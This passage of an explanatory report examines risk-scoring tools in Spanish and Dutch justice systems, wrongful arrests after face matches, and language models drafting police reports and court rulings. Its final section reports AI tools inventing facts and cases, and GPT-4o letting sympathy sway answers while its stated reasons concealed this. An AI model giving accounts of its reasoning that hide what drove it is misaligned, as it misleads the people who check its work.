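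Eticas lacked the access for that. It had been offering the ministry a free, confidential internal audit since 2018, but the ministry never accepted, so Eticas audited VioGén from outside. It also interviewed women and reports that 80% of them described problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their own risk score.

The ministry's researchers tested the form on 7,147 new cases and found that it predicted repeat violence. But most studies of VioGén come from people who helped develop it, as Eticas (2024) points out. The ministry's researchers also note that if a high score brings enough protection to prevent an attack, the prediction will look wrong even though it may have saved the woman's life.

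### RisCanvi and a confusion about accuracy

Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a tool called RisCanvi when they decide on temporary leave, transfers and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that staff interview prisoners about every six months and enter their findings. Staff use a 10-item version for everyone, and a 43-item version for violent offenders and people whom the short version rates as high risk. The program then rates the risk of five outcomes, including violent reoffending and self-harm.

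About 100 of the 750 staff who work with RisCanvi each day are "validators", who decide whether the computed risk level fits the information. A Catalan official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' level matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more", which sounds like an estimate. The head of Eticas, which also audited RisCanvi, told Euronews (2024) that nobody measures how staff handle its suggestions. Frontline staff interviewed for that audit were confused about how the final risk level was determined.

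High agreement may simply mean that the tool is good. According to Catalan authorities cited by Eticas, predictions in a 16-month trial were right 67% of the time when staff used only their own judgment and 75% of the time with the algorithm's help. If those figures are accurate, staff who usually accept the algorithm's result may be right to do so.

The published accuracy figures are easy to misread. In an official 2014 study, RisCanvi rated 77% of the people who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't reoffend as low risk. AlgorithmWatch describes the 77% as the share of people rated medium or high risk who reoffended. That can't be right, because AlgorithmWatch reports in the same article that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong.

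All three numbers are consistent if about 11% of prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, 110 would reoffend, and RisCanvi would flag 85 of them. It would also flag 383 of the 890 who wouldn't reoffend, so only 85 of the 468 flagged prisoners, or 18%, would reoffend. The rating is still useful, because just 5% of prisoners with a low rating would reoffend.

Eticas seems to have made a similar mistake. It reports that 42.7% of prisoners with a medium or high rating didn't reoffend, but 42.7% is almost exactly the share of non-reoffenders whom RisCanvi flagged. If journalists and auditors confuse these figures, prison staff may too. A validator who thinks 77% of flagged prisoners reoffend will be much more reluctant to overrule a high rating than one who knows the figure is 18%.

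Catalonia has updated RisCanvi since that study. The Catalan newspaper Ara reports that an external audit commissioned by the government in 2023 found the tool's predictions about as good as those of comparable tools abroad. The government puts RisCanvi's success rate at 75% to 80% and concedes that it sometimes gives false negatives. Researchers who studied violent incidents inside Catalan prisons recommended improving the risk factors, not only moving the cutoff.

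### Seven years of wrong scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on what conditions would reduce a person's risk of reoffending. When preparing this advice, its staff must use OxRec, the Oxford tool that Fazel and colleagues praised in their review. They used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) checked the software in 2025 and reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that it had never worked correctly since its introduction in 2018.

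| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Swapped formulas for people who had been in prison and people who hadn't | Too low for the first group, too high for the second |
| A weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of 0.571 | Too low for people with drug problems |
| No way to record a severe mental illness, such as psychosis | Too low for people who have one |

The software also wrongly treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had never been there, so the swap happened to give them the right formula.

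To estimate the effect of the errors, the inspectors ran the correct and the faulty calculations on every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. For reoffending in general, the faulty version put 14.4% of combinations in a risk category that was too low and 6.7% in one that was too high. For violent reoffending, it put about 6% in the wrong category. The simulation gives a rare combination as much weight as a common one, so these percentages don't show what share of real people were misclassified. The inspectorate didn't investigate how the errors affected actual advice or sentences, though it found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec.

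OxRec would have had other problems even with correct software. Its weights come from Swedish prisoners of 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch also use it for people awaiting trial. Eleven of its 13 factors are defined differently in the Netherlands, where volunteer work and looking after one's children count as having a job. Its AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in the Dutch validation study.

Probation officers understandably missed the faults. When the software underestimated general risk, it was off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and nobody can tell from a single case that 34% should have been 39%. Officers don't see the weights, and they often never learn whether someone reoffended. An officer who accepted such a score wasn't over-relying on it in the sense used here, because the evidence available to her didn't show that it was wrong. Her managers have less of an excuse, because the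 correct formula was public and anyone could have compared the software with it. The service had neither adequate software tests nor regular checks of the tool's accuracy.

Mental illness is different because an officer may well know that her client has psychosis. She could have allowed for it if someone had told her that OxRec didn't account for it. The inspectorate found that the service didn't explain the tool well enough for staff to recognize when it was less reliable.

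The service encouraged staff to trust OxRec. A training podcast told them that their own judgment was about as reliable as tossing a coin. This exaggerates how bad people are at such predictions, as even the untrained internet users in Dressel and Farid's experiment did better than a coin. Staff who disagree with OxRec have to justify their disagreement. The software asks all staff for their final judgment immediately after showing them OxRec's result, and the two matched in 78% of cases.

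The inspectors also interviewed five probation officers about how they used OxRec. Some gave it as much weight as their own assessment, said it meant they had to think and explain less, and used it to settle doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the tool's result. Five people are too few to show which attitude is more common.

The service has since suspended OxRec and plans to bring it back after repairs. It had told the inspectors that OxRec isn't AI because it doesn't keep learning. The inspectorate disagrees and considers it a high-risk system under the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight. The boundary between AI and ordinary statistics is still debated, and *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec as its test case.

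### Why some officials rarely disagree

The officials in these studies work under very different conditions.

| | What it takes to depart from the tool | Time and information | Who can argue the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bail judges | Often a brief remark | About five minutes | A prosecutor and usually a defense lawyer |
| Spanish police (VioGén) | Written reasons | Inquiries before scoring | Few women know their score |
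| Catalan prison staff (RisCanvi) | A validator's decision | Interviews about every six months | Prisoners, but appeals are very difficult |
| Dutch probation officers (OxRec) | A reasoned argument | Inquiries before scoring | Lawyers, once the report reaches court |

Differences in workload probably don't explain how these groups differ. If lack of time were the main cause of deference, the bail judges should defer the most, but they seem to feel freer to disagree than anyone else in the table. Workload may still affect the same judge from day to day, and one bail judge described leaning on the score more when busy.

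The effort it takes to disagree with the tool fits the pattern better. In Pennsylvania, following the tool meant ordering a report and waiting two months, while ignoring it took no effort. In Spain, an officer can easily accept the result, but to change it he must write down his reasons, and he may be blamed if he lowers a woman's risk level and she is then attacked. Status probably matters too, since judges regard independent judgment as the core of their job, while police and probation officers have superiors who have told them to use the tool.

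People who object to a score could also make a difference, since they can point out what it leaves out. When a VioGén officer accepts a low risk level, the victim has the most reason to object but usually doesn't know the level. In the American courts, a defense lawyer could object, but judges in some of them told Esthappan that a shortage of public defenders left many defendants without a lawyer.

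These explanations are plausible but untested, because the places differ in too many ways at once. The agreement rates in Spain and the Netherlands also measure how often staff accept a risk level, while the rate in Kentucky measures how often judges followed the legislature's recommendation, which also depends on how judges weigh the harms.

### What a low override rate can mean

To see how much an agreement rate leaves open, let a be the share of cases in which an official would have agreed with the tool anyway, and let s be the share of the remaining cases in which he gives way to it. If he never abandons a conclusion that the tool shares, then

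observed agreement = a + (1 − a)s.

Very different officials can produce the same 95%.

| Would have agreed anyway (a) | Gives way after disagreeing (s) | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 60% | 87.5% | 95% |

The tool has no influence on the official in the top row, while the one in the bottom row gives up his own view almost every time. Eticas's claim that VioGén in effect makes the decision would be fair for the bottom row but wrong for the top one. The 78% agreement between Dutch probation officers and OxRec is just as ambiguous. The officers could have never given way to the tool, or they could have agreed with it anyway in 60% of cases and given way in 45% of the rest.

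A high average agreement rate can also hide frequent disagreement in the difficult cases, which matter most. If 90 of 100 cases are obvious and everyone agrees on them, an agreement rate of 95% means that officials changed the result in half of the ten difficult cases.

An agency could measure s by having staff record their own assessment before they see the score, but this wouldn't show whether they were right to defer to the score.

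OxRec's faults give researchers an unusual chance to recalculate the scores in past cases and see whether staff departed from the tool more often when it put someone in the wrong category. People with psychosis would be a particularly good test, because their scores were too low for a reason that a careful officer might have noticed. If staff accepted wrong categories less often than correct ones, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did, their judgment gave at least some protection. If there was no difference, they weren't catching these errors, however often they overrode the tool.

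## Wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches

Police have repeatedly arrested people after a mistaken face match when they already had evidence that might have exposed the mistake, such as a scar or a bank record, or could easily have got it. A wrong match should be much easier to catch than the error in OxRec's score, because police only have to check whether the suspect is the person on the video. A probation officer could hardly have noticed that OxRec's score was a few percentage points too low.

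### How a face search works

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that is often a frame from a security camera. The software scores each face in a database for its similarity to the probe image and gives the operator a list of the highest-scoring faces. The list can contain dozens or even hundreds of faces, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man. The right person may be far down the list or missing from it.

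Some systems show the score as a percentage, which is easy to misread. A score of 93% means that two faces are similar by the software's own measure, not that there is a 93% chance they belong to the same person. That chance also depends on how many faces the software searched.

Florida police can search a database called FACES, which held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Take a round 40 million photos, each of a different person, and suppose an innocent person's photo has a one in ten million chance of scoring above the cutoff. If N is the number of photos and f is that chance, the average number of false matches per search is

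N × f = 40,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 4.

The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, or about 98%.

Suppose police run 100 searches, the culprit is in the database for 50 of them, and the software finds him in 45. Police would get 45 right matches and about 400 wrong ones, so only one match in ten would be right. With the same software and cutoff, but a database of 400,000 photos that included the culprit just as often, they would get 45 right matches and about four wrong ones, so more than nine in ten would be right.

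A bigger database also contains closer lookalikes, since the most similar of 40 million strangers will usually look more like the culprit than the most similar of 400,000. Dark, blurry or angled images make mistakes more likely because they give the software less to compare.

### How a lead becomes an arrest

Police departments commonly have a policy of treating a face match only as a lead. Officers usually take several more steps before an arrest, and each step can look like independent confirmation of the match.

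An officer typically compares the candidate's photo with the probe image. But the software picked the candidate because the two faces look alike, so an innocent candidate will often pass this check. Dillon's complaint cites average error rates of about 30% for professional facial examiners on simulated face recognition tasks.

A witness may then view a photo lineup. Police surround the suspect's photo with "fillers", photos of innocent people who resemble him. If the software chose the suspect because he looks like the culprit, and police chose the fillers because they look like the suspect, the suspect will probably look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, even if he is innocent.

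Suppose police put each of 100 matches from the large database in a separate six-photo lineup. Ten of the 100 people are guilty, and witnesses pick eight of them. Witnesses would pick an ordinary innocent suspect about one time in six, but they might pick an innocent lookalike 70% of the time.

| If the 90 innocent suspects are | Guilty people picked | Innocent people picked | Share of those picked who are guilty |
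|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suspects | 8 | 15 | 35% |
| Lookalikes from a face search | 8 | 63 | 11% |

A detective who treated the witness's choice as independent evidence would think the chance of guilt had risen from 10% to 35%, when it had hardly changed.

The judge who decides on an arrest warrant depends on the officer's account, and may count a face match and the lineup or visual check that followed it as independent evidence when they are not. Some officers don't mention the face search at all. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, accuse Maryland police of concealing it from the court in the case of Kimberlee Williams. A judge who doesn't know that a face search produced the suspect has no reason to think that a lineup or visual check just repeats the search's error.

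Once a judge has signed the warrant, officers elsewhere can arrest the person it names without reviewing the evidence. If she is in another state, a judge at the extradition hearing mainly checks whether she is the person named in the warrant, not whether she committed the crime.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office submitted pictures of the man to a face search and reported "a 93% match on facial features" with Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon's lawyers allege that an officer had used his cell phone to photograph the security video on a computer screen, with the man's face partly in shadow and turned to one side.

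The lead investigator phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had described the man on the video as a regular customer. The investigator also requested a search of license plate readers, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. The plate search is weak evidence, since Dillon could have come in another car. The manager's remark is much stronger, because Dillon lived five hours away and was very unlikely to be a regular at that McDonald's.

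But more than two months after the incident, the manager also picked Dillon from six photos and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had been too busy on the night to follow what the man said to the girl, and nobody showed the girl the photos.

According to the complaint, the warrant application included the 93% match and the manager's choice but left out the phone call, the plate search, the distance and the remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

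He sued in June 2026. His lawyers first said the search had used FACES and sued the sheriff who runs it. They dropped the sheriff from the case in July, and they don't say in the amended complaint which program produced the 93%.

### Angela Lipps and the photo on a fake ID

More of the facts are settled in the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, because the police chief in Fargo, North Dakota, admitted several mistakes. In spring 2025, a woman with a fake military ID withdrew large sums from banks in the Fargo area. Police in neighboring West Fargo ran the photo from a fake ID through their own face search program, which returned Lipps as a possible match. They then shared her name with Fargo police.

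Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also searched the surveillance photos of the woman in the bank, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). They also assumed that the suspect in their own case had used the same ID, the chief said in WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*.

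A fraudster can put a stranger's photo on a fake ID. If the photo was of Lipps, the software matched her face correctly and the detectives were wrong to conclude that she was the woman in the bank, so more accurate software wouldn't have helped her.

A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driver's license photo and social media accounts, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). Court documents cite similar facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to Underhill's *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months* (2026). But Lipps's lawsuit alleges that she and the woman in the video differed in build, facial features and tattoos. West Fargo detectives had the same match but charged nobody in their own case because they didn't have enough evidence.

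US Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee and then nearly two months in Fargo, where she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. The face match doesn't explain all of her time in jail. Part of her time in Tennessee involved alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), and FindLaw also points to her attempt to contest extradition. On December 12 her lawyer told Fargo police about evidence of an alibi. According to the complaint, bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The prosecutor, judge and detective agreed to dismiss the charges on December 23.

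According to Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), the chief at first defended the investigation and said the process had "a number of checks and balances". A prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case, but if they relied on the detectives' account, they had little chance of catching the mistaken assumption behind it. A week later the chief apologized to the public. He did not apologize to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Fargo's lawyers deny all her allegations and have asked a federal judge to dismiss her $10 million suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

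### One match used in three counties

Kimberlee Williams's case involved even more hearsay. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to Crimedex, a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photo.

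The investigator told police in the first county that face recognition software had identified Williams, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, "a suspect in" the first county's case. The identifications in all three counties therefore came from a single search by an unknown person, but in the other two counties they looked like part of a pattern of crime.

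Williams lived in Oklahoma, and her social media posts from the time were location-tagged there. One theft involved a fraudulent check made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, but nobody investigated it. The detectives compared photos and thought the two women looked alike. In June 2021, guards at an Oklahoma military base found the warrants during a routine ID check, and Williams spent six months in jail before the last charges were dropped. This account comes from the ACLU, which has written to the police departments on her behalf.

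### Alvi Choudhury and the British test results

In Britain, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles from his home in Southampton. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that Choudhury had no convictions. His photo, which was more than four years old, was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Officers held him for almost ten hours, but those who came to interview him quickly agreed he wasn't the man in the picture.

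Gould also cites government test results for this kind of search. The false positive rate was 5.3% for Asian males and 0% for white males. By age, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76. Choudhury belongs to both high-rate groups, which suggests that officers should have been especially careful with his match, though it can't prove why the software picked him. Under British police guidance, they were already supposed to treat matches only as investigative leads.

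### Fifteen known cases and an unknown total

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026) reported 15 known cases in the United States. Most of those arrested were Black, according to Yu and Wessler, though Williams is white.

The list leaves out at least two cases, which bring the total to at least 17. A man named Perryman spent five days in detention in Minnesota although he had forearm tattoos that the suspect lacked, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2023). Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead, writing that police can't arrest someone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge hasn't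 decided whether the detective is liable, and the detective denies wrongdoing. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes what appears to be another case, in Jacksonville.

These arrests can also take years to become public. Williams's took almost five, and others may never become public, because police don't always disclose the search and some defendants plead guilty. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives used FACES to identify Willie Allen Lynch as the seller of $50 worth of crack cocaine, although the match had a low confidence rating. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he couldn't get the information he needed to challenge it. He isn't on the ACLU's list, and the match may have been right.

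The 17 known cases show that wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches happen, but no one can calculate how often, because there is no national count of arrests that began with a face match. The number of searches is a poor substitute, since many searches never lead to an arrest. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), so dividing 17 by all searches across the country would make wrongful arrests look extremely rare.

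The known cases are an unusual sample. Dillon, Lipps and Williams lived hundreds of miles from the crime and could show that police had the wrong person. Someone who lived three blocks away and was home alone would have found it much harder to clear his name. The known cases may therefore make police look worse at noticing obvious evidence than they usually are, since cases with no such evidence rarely come to light. Cases in which an officer checked a match and correctly dropped it don't become news either.

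### The case for face search

Face search can be very accurate when the photos are good. In a 2018 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best programs failed to find the right person in only about 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photos, compared with 4% in 2014. But those searches used fairly clear photos, not pictures of a computer screen. The figure also counts failures to find someone who is in the database, so it doesn't measure how many innocent lookalikes appear when the culprit isn't there.

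Supporters also say the technology produces leads quickly and solves cases that might otherwise go unsolved, according to *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit*, which gives no figures. The claim is plausible. In the invented example, a search of 40 million photos gave police an average of four or five names, and the culprit was among them 45% of the time. That is far too little evidence to arrest anyone on the list, but an excellent start for a detective with no suspect. A department that refused to look at such a list would be trusting the tool too little, and some burglars and people who prey on children would stay free.

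Many in policing and the facial recognition industry blame investigators for these wrongful arrests. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, argues that the failures come from police treating possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of as leads. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) reports that the chief blamed overlooked steps and "a lack of knowledge." His department has since adopted a written policy on face searches.

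This argument is partly right, but Jacksonville Beach already had a rule that matches were "strictly investigative leads", and Osorio's lawsuit describes a similar policy in Kentucky. The Jacksonville Beach rule didn't specify what officers had to check before seeking a warrant. A department can't assume that a safeguard will make the tool safe if officers can easily skip it.

### Automation bias or poor detective work?

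Dillon's case fits automation bias best. If his complaint is accurate, the investigator followed the match despite several pieces of contrary evidence, some of which the investigator had gathered himself. But a witness had also said she was 100% sure, and detectives sometimes ignore contrary evidence after a confident identification even when no software is involved.

The Lipps case looks more like poor investigation than automation bias. Fargo's detectives misunderstood which photo West Fargo police had searched, and Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had been in North Dakota. Automation bias may have made the detectives less curious, but West Fargo police had the same match and didn't seek charges.

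In Williams's case, two of the three police departments may not have known that software was involved. Their detectives seem to have trusted a bank investigator's word, so automation bias can't easily explain what they did.

The Dutch police officers in the experiment by Selten and colleagues kept to their own judgment when a computer disagreed with them, which seems inconsistent with these arrests. The difference may be that a detective with no suspect has no opinion for the software to contradict. The match gives him his first theory of the case, which he may then defend as his own. Dillon recalls the investigator saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was "convinced" it was Dillon.

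Both explanations probably apply, to degrees that vary by case. Some detectives were careless long before face search existed, but without it a detective in Fargo would have been very unlikely to find a woman 1,200 miles away who resembled his suspect. Face search makes such mistakes easier by supplying innocent people who resemble the suspect. To measure how much automation bias adds, researchers could give detectives identical case files, tell some that the name came from software and others that it came from a bank clerk, and see which group checks the alibi more often.

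## Language models that draft reports and rulings

The judge who signed the warrant for Robert Dillon's arrest had to rely on what the police had written. Language models now write first drafts of some police reports, and several courts are trying them for research memos and rulings. These drafts can influence a case even if they don't recommend anything.

### How a draft can change a decision

Suppose the man suspected of the hardware store burglary tells an officer, "I was in there at lunchtime buying paint," and her body camera records it. A draft report could leave the remark out, state that he "said he had bought paint at the store that day", or state that he "admitted being inside the store". Both wordings are accurate, but a prosecutor who reads only the second might take it for part of a confession.

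The officer edits the draft before filing it. She will probably notice a wrong street name, but a missing remark is harder to notice because nothing on the page shows that it was left out. The draft may also affect what she remembers. In experiments beginning in the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus found that misleading details people encounter after an event can become part of their memory of it. An officer who reads the software's account before writing down her own could later testify in good faith to something the software got wrong.

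A ruling depends heavily on how the draft frames the question. Suppose police searched a car and say the driver agreed. The draft could ask whether he said yes, or whether he felt free to say no with three officers standing around him. A judge who sees only the first question could answer it correctly and never consider the driver's best argument.

In KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), Los Angeles District Attorney Nathan Hochman worries that a drafted ruling could sway a judge before she has done her own analysis, and he mentions drafts by human clerks too. Law clerks have always had this kind of influence, but a clerk usually works for one judge, who gets to know the clerk's habits. If a model tends to describe searches from the police's point of view, every court that uses it gets drafts with the same slant.

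This worry is plausible because, in the experiments with altered COMPAS scores, people's ratings moved toward the score they saw. To test it directly, researchers could give judges the same motion with drafts that reach opposite conclusions and compare their rulings.

### Why a draft is harder to check than a score

An officer checking a drafted report has to compare every statement with the recording and then think about what is missing. This is more work than checking a PSA score, which a defense lawyer can do by comparing nine answers with her client's record.

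Suppose a report makes 40 factual statements and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1% per statement, that chance falls to about 4%. An officer would then see an error-free draft about 24 times out of 25, and would probably start reading less closely.

Across 1,000 reports, the older model would make about 400 errors. If officers caught 90% of them, 40 would remain. The better model would make about 40 errors. If officers still caught 90%, four would remain, but if they caught only 40%, 24 would remain. The reports would still improve, though by much less than the model did.

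A department can measure this by having someone compare a random sample of finished reports with the video. It can't learn much from how often officers edit the drafts, for the same reason that a judge's override rate doesn't show whether her overrides are right.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

Axon, a large maker of police body cameras, introduced Draft One in April 2024. The program transcribes body camera audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative for the officer to complete and correct. Because the program works from sound, it can miss a nod or a hand moving toward a pocket unless someone mentions the gesture aloud.

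Report-writing software can also mistake background sound for part of the incident. When police in Heber City, Utah, tried it out, one draft said that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. That mistake was harmless because it was obvious, but a line about a gun from a television crime drama would be much easier to overlook.

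The main argument for these programs is that they save officers time. Ian Adams and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial of 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, published in 2024. Across 755 reports, AI assistance did not significantly change how long the writing took. Perhaps officers used the time they saved to check the drafts. The trial did not measure whether the reports became more or less accurate.

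Drafting tools have done better in legal work. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, cite an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) in which newer tools raised law students' productivity by about 30% to more than 100% on tasks such as drafting complaints. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a complaint takes research and careful composition, while a routine police report is a short account by someone who was there.

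In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police it would not accept reports written with AI assistance. It had seen a draft that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene.

### California's AI clerk

Two of California's largest courts are testing Learned Hand, a tool that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (May 2026). In Los Angeles, where the pilot began in February, six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings in civil cases. In Riverside County, seven attorneys use it for civil and probate work, but not for tentative rulings.

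The roughly $314,000 Los Angeles contract also covers two kinds of criminal motion: defendants' requests to exclude evidence and convicted people's requests for another chance at freedom. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool only on motions that judges have already decided and is months or years away from adopting it. However, the contract permits testing on live cases.

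The tool's role could easily grow in small steps. Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, proposed that Riverside start with a common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes". Among criminal matters, the court suggested those with the largest paper records, such as death penalty petitions and parole revocation. At a lunch for Los Angeles judges, two colleagues said the tool could one day draft tentative decisions on claims that racial bias tainted a conviction. The court's executive officer and Klapper deny any such plan, though the contract would allow it.

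One judge at the lunch feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". A tentative denial would be especially risky when the court is deciding whether a prisoner's petition deserves a lawyer and a hearing, because the prisoner may have nobody to point out what the draft missed.

According to KFI AM 640, Klapper says court systems in ten states use Learned Hand, including Michigan's Supreme Court. Surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. That use could be anything from searching for a case to drafting a whole order, so the surveys are weak evidence of how much judges rely on the tools.

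### Invented cases and an invented football match

In July 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew error-filled orders in civil cases. They explained why in letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October. A law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, an AI tool, and an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT against the judge's policy. Both offices issued the drafts before the usual review and citation check, and lawyers in the cases then noticed the errors.

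In a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer prepared an order that cited two apparently fictitious cases, and the trial judge signed it without looking them up. The state's Court of Appeals threw the order out in June 2025.

Prosecutors have made similar mistakes. CalMatters cites a *Sacramento Bee* report that AI use led to errors in four cases handled by prosecutors in Nevada County, California. Lawyers are supposed to read cases before citing them, but that check evidently failed before the filings reached a judge.

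An AI assistant gave British police false intelligence. In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised local officials to bar fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham, and the officials did so. The force's report mentioned a recent match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told a committee of Parliament that the error came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying the error came from Microsoft's Copilot. He retired the same month.

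Anyone could have caught the mistake by checking a list of fixtures. The chief inspector of constabulary found several other inaccuracies in the force's case for the ban and blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports existing beliefs. The force may have missed the false match because it fitted its argument. Similarly, Dutch officers in the experiment by Selten and colleagues trusted a computer mainly when it agreed with them.

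These cases can't be used to estimate how often drafts are wrong. The researcher Damien Charlotin has recorded nearly 90 cases of AI mistakes in California's state and federal courts since August 2024, according to CalMatters. Those courts handle millions of cases, but nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors went unnoticed. The recorded errors are also the easy ones to prove, because anyone can search for a cited case and find that it doesn't exist. If a report leaves out a suspect's explanation, the omission may never be noticed.

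### Language models against federal judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes a controlled experiment comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges on an appeal that other researchers had already given to the judges. A military leader was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes. Half of the judges saw a precedent that supported the conviction, and the other half saw one that supported reversing it. The defendant was described either as a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or as an unrepentant one who mocked the court. His attitude had no obvious bearing on the legal question.

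The judges upheld the unrepentant man's conviction about 35 percentage points more often than the remorseful man's, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its rulings. The judges and GPT-4o differed most when the precedent supported convicting the remorseful man. GPT-4o upheld that conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did.

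Each version of the case had only about eight judges, and the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so they were free to disagree with it. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the trial judgment and precedent because the originals were too long for it. When Posner and Saran reran the experiment on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with the full documents, its decisions also followed precedent and were not affected by sympathy. Sympathy did affect the decisions of some other models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

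When the researchers asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the defendant's character did affect its answers, but its stated reasons never included this. The human judges didn't mention sympathy either. This is worrying for anyone who has to check a draft, because even a well-argued opinion may not reveal what influenced it, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The experiment in *Silicon Formalism* used a more ordinary case. A woman had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-economic harm in a car accident. In the experiment, Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. In one version the answer depended on where the accident happened, and in another it depended mainly on where both people lived.

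| Decision maker | Followed the law, as the experiment defined it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5's score comes from 200 runs on only eight versions of one dispute. This is good evidence that the model was consistent, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle other areas of law. A model can also be consistent and wrong. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was correct in every run under one legal test but in none under the other.

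The judges also did better than the 52% figure suggests. They had only 50 minutes. Posner and Saran also point out that one of the two legal tests required judges to weigh several connections to each state, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable uses of discretion. The judges chose the state with the cap in 31% of cases, although it was the correct choice in 46% according to the experiment's answer key. They may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation.

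*Judge AI* argues that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it decided like law students who had taken part in the same experiment, and few people want law students as judges. This argument isn't very convincing. Students may be unsuited to the job because they have never run a trial or assessed a witness, not because they follow precedent, so GPT-4o's resemblance to them in following precedent doesn't mean it shares their other weaknesses.

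### How easily a model changes its mind

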